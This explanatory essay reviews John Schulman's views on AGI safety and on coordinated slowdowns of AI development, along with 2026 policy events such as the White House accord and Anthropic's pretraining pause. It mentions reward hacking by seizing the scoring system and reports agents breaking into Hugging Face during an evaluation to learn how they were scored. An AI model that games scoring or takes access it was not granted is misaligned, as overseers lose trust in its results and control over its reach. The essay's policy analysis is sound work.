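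After several hundred such updates, training on examples causes catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses general abilities it had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the model much less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Millidge sees a basic conflict between staying flexible and staying stable. A model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so labs keep starting again with a new one. The three guests expected the gap between new models to shrink from months to weeks, days and eventually hours, at which point the problem would be more or less solved.

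Patel still thinks this weakness matters. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is totally wrong to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. His forecast doesn't require that, because he expects AI to automate AI research first. Kokotajlo expects the automated researchers to then find a way for AI to learn quickly from experience.

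O'Neill thinks this gets the order wrong. He considers automating AI research roughly equivalent to superintelligence, because so much work depends on continual learning and on keeping track of very large amounts of context. But Schulman thinks AI research may be one of the easier jobs for AI, because so much of it is code and mathematics. If he is right, models could become superhuman at AI research while they are still frustrating to work with in an ordinary office.

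## Are AI companies ready, and could they agree to slow down?

AI companies have done some of what Schulman suggested in 2024, but they have not agreed to slow down together. Anthropic has chosen to delay training its next model, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. Nearly all of these measures are voluntary, and forecasters expect Anthropic's delay to barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

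### Schulman's plan for early AGI

Schulman told Patel that if AGI came much sooner than expected, OpenAI might slow down training and deployment a little until it was fairly sure it could handle the model safely. It might not train an even smarter model, or might train one only in a sandbox, sealed off from other computer systems. It might also limit how widely it released the model it had. OpenAI would need a good grasp of what the model could do and was going to do, and Schulman admitted that the company's understanding was still rudimentary in many ways.

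A company that slowed down alone would soon lose its lead, so each has a reason to compromise on safety to stay ahead. Schulman therefore thought the few organizations training the largest models would need to agree on limits. They could pause training, pause releases, or avoid the riskier kinds of training.

Schulman thought AI companies could agree to slow down because training their models is too expensive and complicated for anyone to do at home. But he wasn't sure how they would keep to the agreement for long. He didn't explain why, but there are obvious reasons for doubt. A company gains more by cheating the longer everyone else holds back, and as training gets cheaper, new companies appear that aren't part of the agreement.

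### What would a pause wait for?

When Patel asked what the companies would be waiting for, Schulman said he didn't have a good answer. He described a good outcome, in which developers solve the technical problems of alignment well enough to release very capable AIs that do what people want and that nobody can use to cause a catastrophe, but he couldn't give a general test for when a model was safe enough to end the pause.

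Schulman hoped companies wouldn't have to lock everything down, because that would lead to a "big buildup in potential energy". He preferred them to keep releasing models, each a little better than the last, with safety improving as much as capability, and to slow down if things started to look scary. That way, people can learn from small failures before they face large ones.

If a model was suddenly much more capable than its predecessor, Schulman wanted several layers of protection. Developers would test it in simulated deployments that were much more likely to go wrong than the real one. The model would have to behave well and resist misuse, and developers would monitor it for problems after release, perhaps with the help of other AIs. During training, they would keep testing for sudden jumps in ability and for signs that the model might turn against them.

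### Would gradual releases be enough?

The 2024 interview pleasantly surprised Mowshowitz. He thought Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was far less confused about this than most people in similar positions. Mowshowitz had never heard a good plan for what to do if several companies reached AGI early and at the same time, but he thought Schulman's ideas pointed in roughly the right direction.

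However, he considered the proposed slowdown radically insufficient for something as dangerous as AGI. He also thought the plan relied too much on gradual change. Developers can patch today's models with messy fixes, but he expected these to stop working on a model that could outsmart its developers. Many of Schulman's assumptions might then fail at the same time, because the model had become capable enough to be dangerous.

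Layered protection can be much weaker when the safeguards share a weakness. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If they fail independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three, but the figure could be as high as one in ten if a clever model can use the same trick against all of them.

Gradual releases also help only if developers have time to learn from each one. If new models eventually arrive hours apart, as Schulman now expects, each step might still be small, but nobody could test a model thoroughly before the next one replaced it.

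Some readers who commented on Mowshowitz's review were much harsher. One objected to how often Schulman said "maybe", even about basic precautions such as sandboxing, and concluded that OpenAI's talk of safety was lip service. Another warned that the company's safety work might end up as security theatre. A few improvised answers can't prove either charge, especially since Schulman was not yet responsible for alignment. But Patel asked him directly what the plan was, and if OpenAI had a detailed one, a cofounder running post-training would probably have known about it.

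### Would a model seek power to finish a task?

Schulman also doubted that a model would try to seize power while doing an ordinary task. The usual worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals all have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any task. He found it hard to see why a model would want to take over the world before writing a simple web app. He accepted that an instruction like "make money" might lead to nefarious behavior.

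The distinction makes sense because an app is finished once it works, while there is always more money to make. RLHF also felt very safe to Schulman, because the model was only trying to produce a message that people would approve of.

Reward hacking is possible even on a small, well-specified task, because a model may be able to raise its score by gaining access to the system that calculates it. Schulman acknowledged that a model using tools over many steps might have reason to do "a lot of wacky things" on the way to its result. Mowshowitz thought Schulman was still too quick to dismiss the danger.

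In August 2026, METR investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. It found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked. That is far from a plan to take over the world, and some hacking was to be expected in an evaluation of cybersecurity skills. But the incident shows that agents can seek access they aren't supposed to have even without an open-ended goal like making money.

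In 2024 Schulman said this was nothing to be scared of yet, because it was hard to get models to do anything coherent. He wanted developers to take the question seriously once models got really good, and they are now really good at long coding tasks.

### Keeping people in charge

Schulman wanted people to oversee important decisions even once AI could run a whole company successfully. Patel doubted that competition would allow it. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If human decisions take up a tenth of a project's time, AI can make the project at most ten times as fast, however quickly it does everything else. A rival that left no decisions to people would not have this limit.

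If companies run without people began to outcompete the rest, Schulman said, governments would have to prohibit them. Every country would need to adopt the rule, or the companies supplying the models would need to insist on it, which he admitted would be hard. But he thought AI-run companies might look better in the short term while carrying a higher risk of disastrous failure. If so, there would be a practical reason to keep people involved, and making people liable for the damage might strengthen it.

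Schulman's current company, Thinking Machines, hopes to make human involvement worthwhile. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, published in July 2026, it says its mission is to build AI that extends human will and judgment. Schulman had similarly told Patel in 2024 that models should mostly be an extension of people's will. The company argues that much useful knowledge is local, constantly changing and hard to write down, like a chef's sense of how to improve a recipe. It says AI can advance quickly on its own in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing is hidden, but expects AI to do better elsewhere by working with the people who have this knowledge.

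If that is right, competition will reward companies that keep people involved. But if AI can pick up the knowledge by watching, Patel's problem returns, and so does the need for regulation. Thinking Machines builds tools for customizing models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

The company also wants what it calls decentralized alignment. A handful of labs now decide what values most AI has, and the company worries that someone could capture that power. It would rather let people and organizations train models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to reflect their own values. It acknowledges that giving people this ability can also lead to harm, and says it is researching ways to make models safer without taking ownership away from users.

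The statement doesn't discuss slowing down, and its approach doesn't fit well with Schulman's 2024 plan. Customizing a model is much cheaper than training one of the largest models from scratch, so a few companies could still agree to limit the largest training runs. But when customers control a model's weights, the developer can't easily monitor or withdraw it.

### What Schulman now says about slowing down

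Schulman still thinks companies may need to coordinate. In July 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the option to buy time, and say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

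In a personal comment, Schulman wrote that he had signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A company willing to slow down if its rivals do needs to know that they are willing too, and they need to know the same about it. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. This went further than what he told Patel in 2024, but he still didn't say what the mechanisms should be or what would trigger them.

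Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also signed the statement, and he soon went further. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some of the other largest AI companies backed the call.

### The White House accord

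On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord that was much weaker than an agreement to slow down. It covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no deadlines until December 3. Each company now has until December 31 to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

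Audits and monitoring are part of what Schulman wanted, and outside checks on companies' claims would make a later agreement easier to trust. But none of these measures limits what a company may train or release. The accord is also nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

Some state laws are binding. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these requirements sets a limit on how fast companies develop AI.

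### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is closer to what Schulman described in 2024. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. No incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

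Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, so that new models can't immediately speed up the development of their successors.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. The waiting periods would cause a longer delay because they apply to one model after another. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate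 how long such periods would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

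These figures are very uncertain, and because both sets come from the same model, they don't confirm each other. They also leave out the main purpose of Anthropic's delay. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the delay didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all. But Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day wait would gain only about four months.

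The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. At first he took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revised his estimate to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) still considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

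### An agreement would have to include China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. He wants the US to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He also proposes a US law that would turn some of today's promises into obligations. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and it would let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

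Lifland supports much of this but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei himself estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a slowdown in the US alone could use up that lead within a year. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

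Daniel Kokotajlo, his colleague at the AI Futures Project, told Patel in November that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But they agreed that the world needs a workable plan, and that the US should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.
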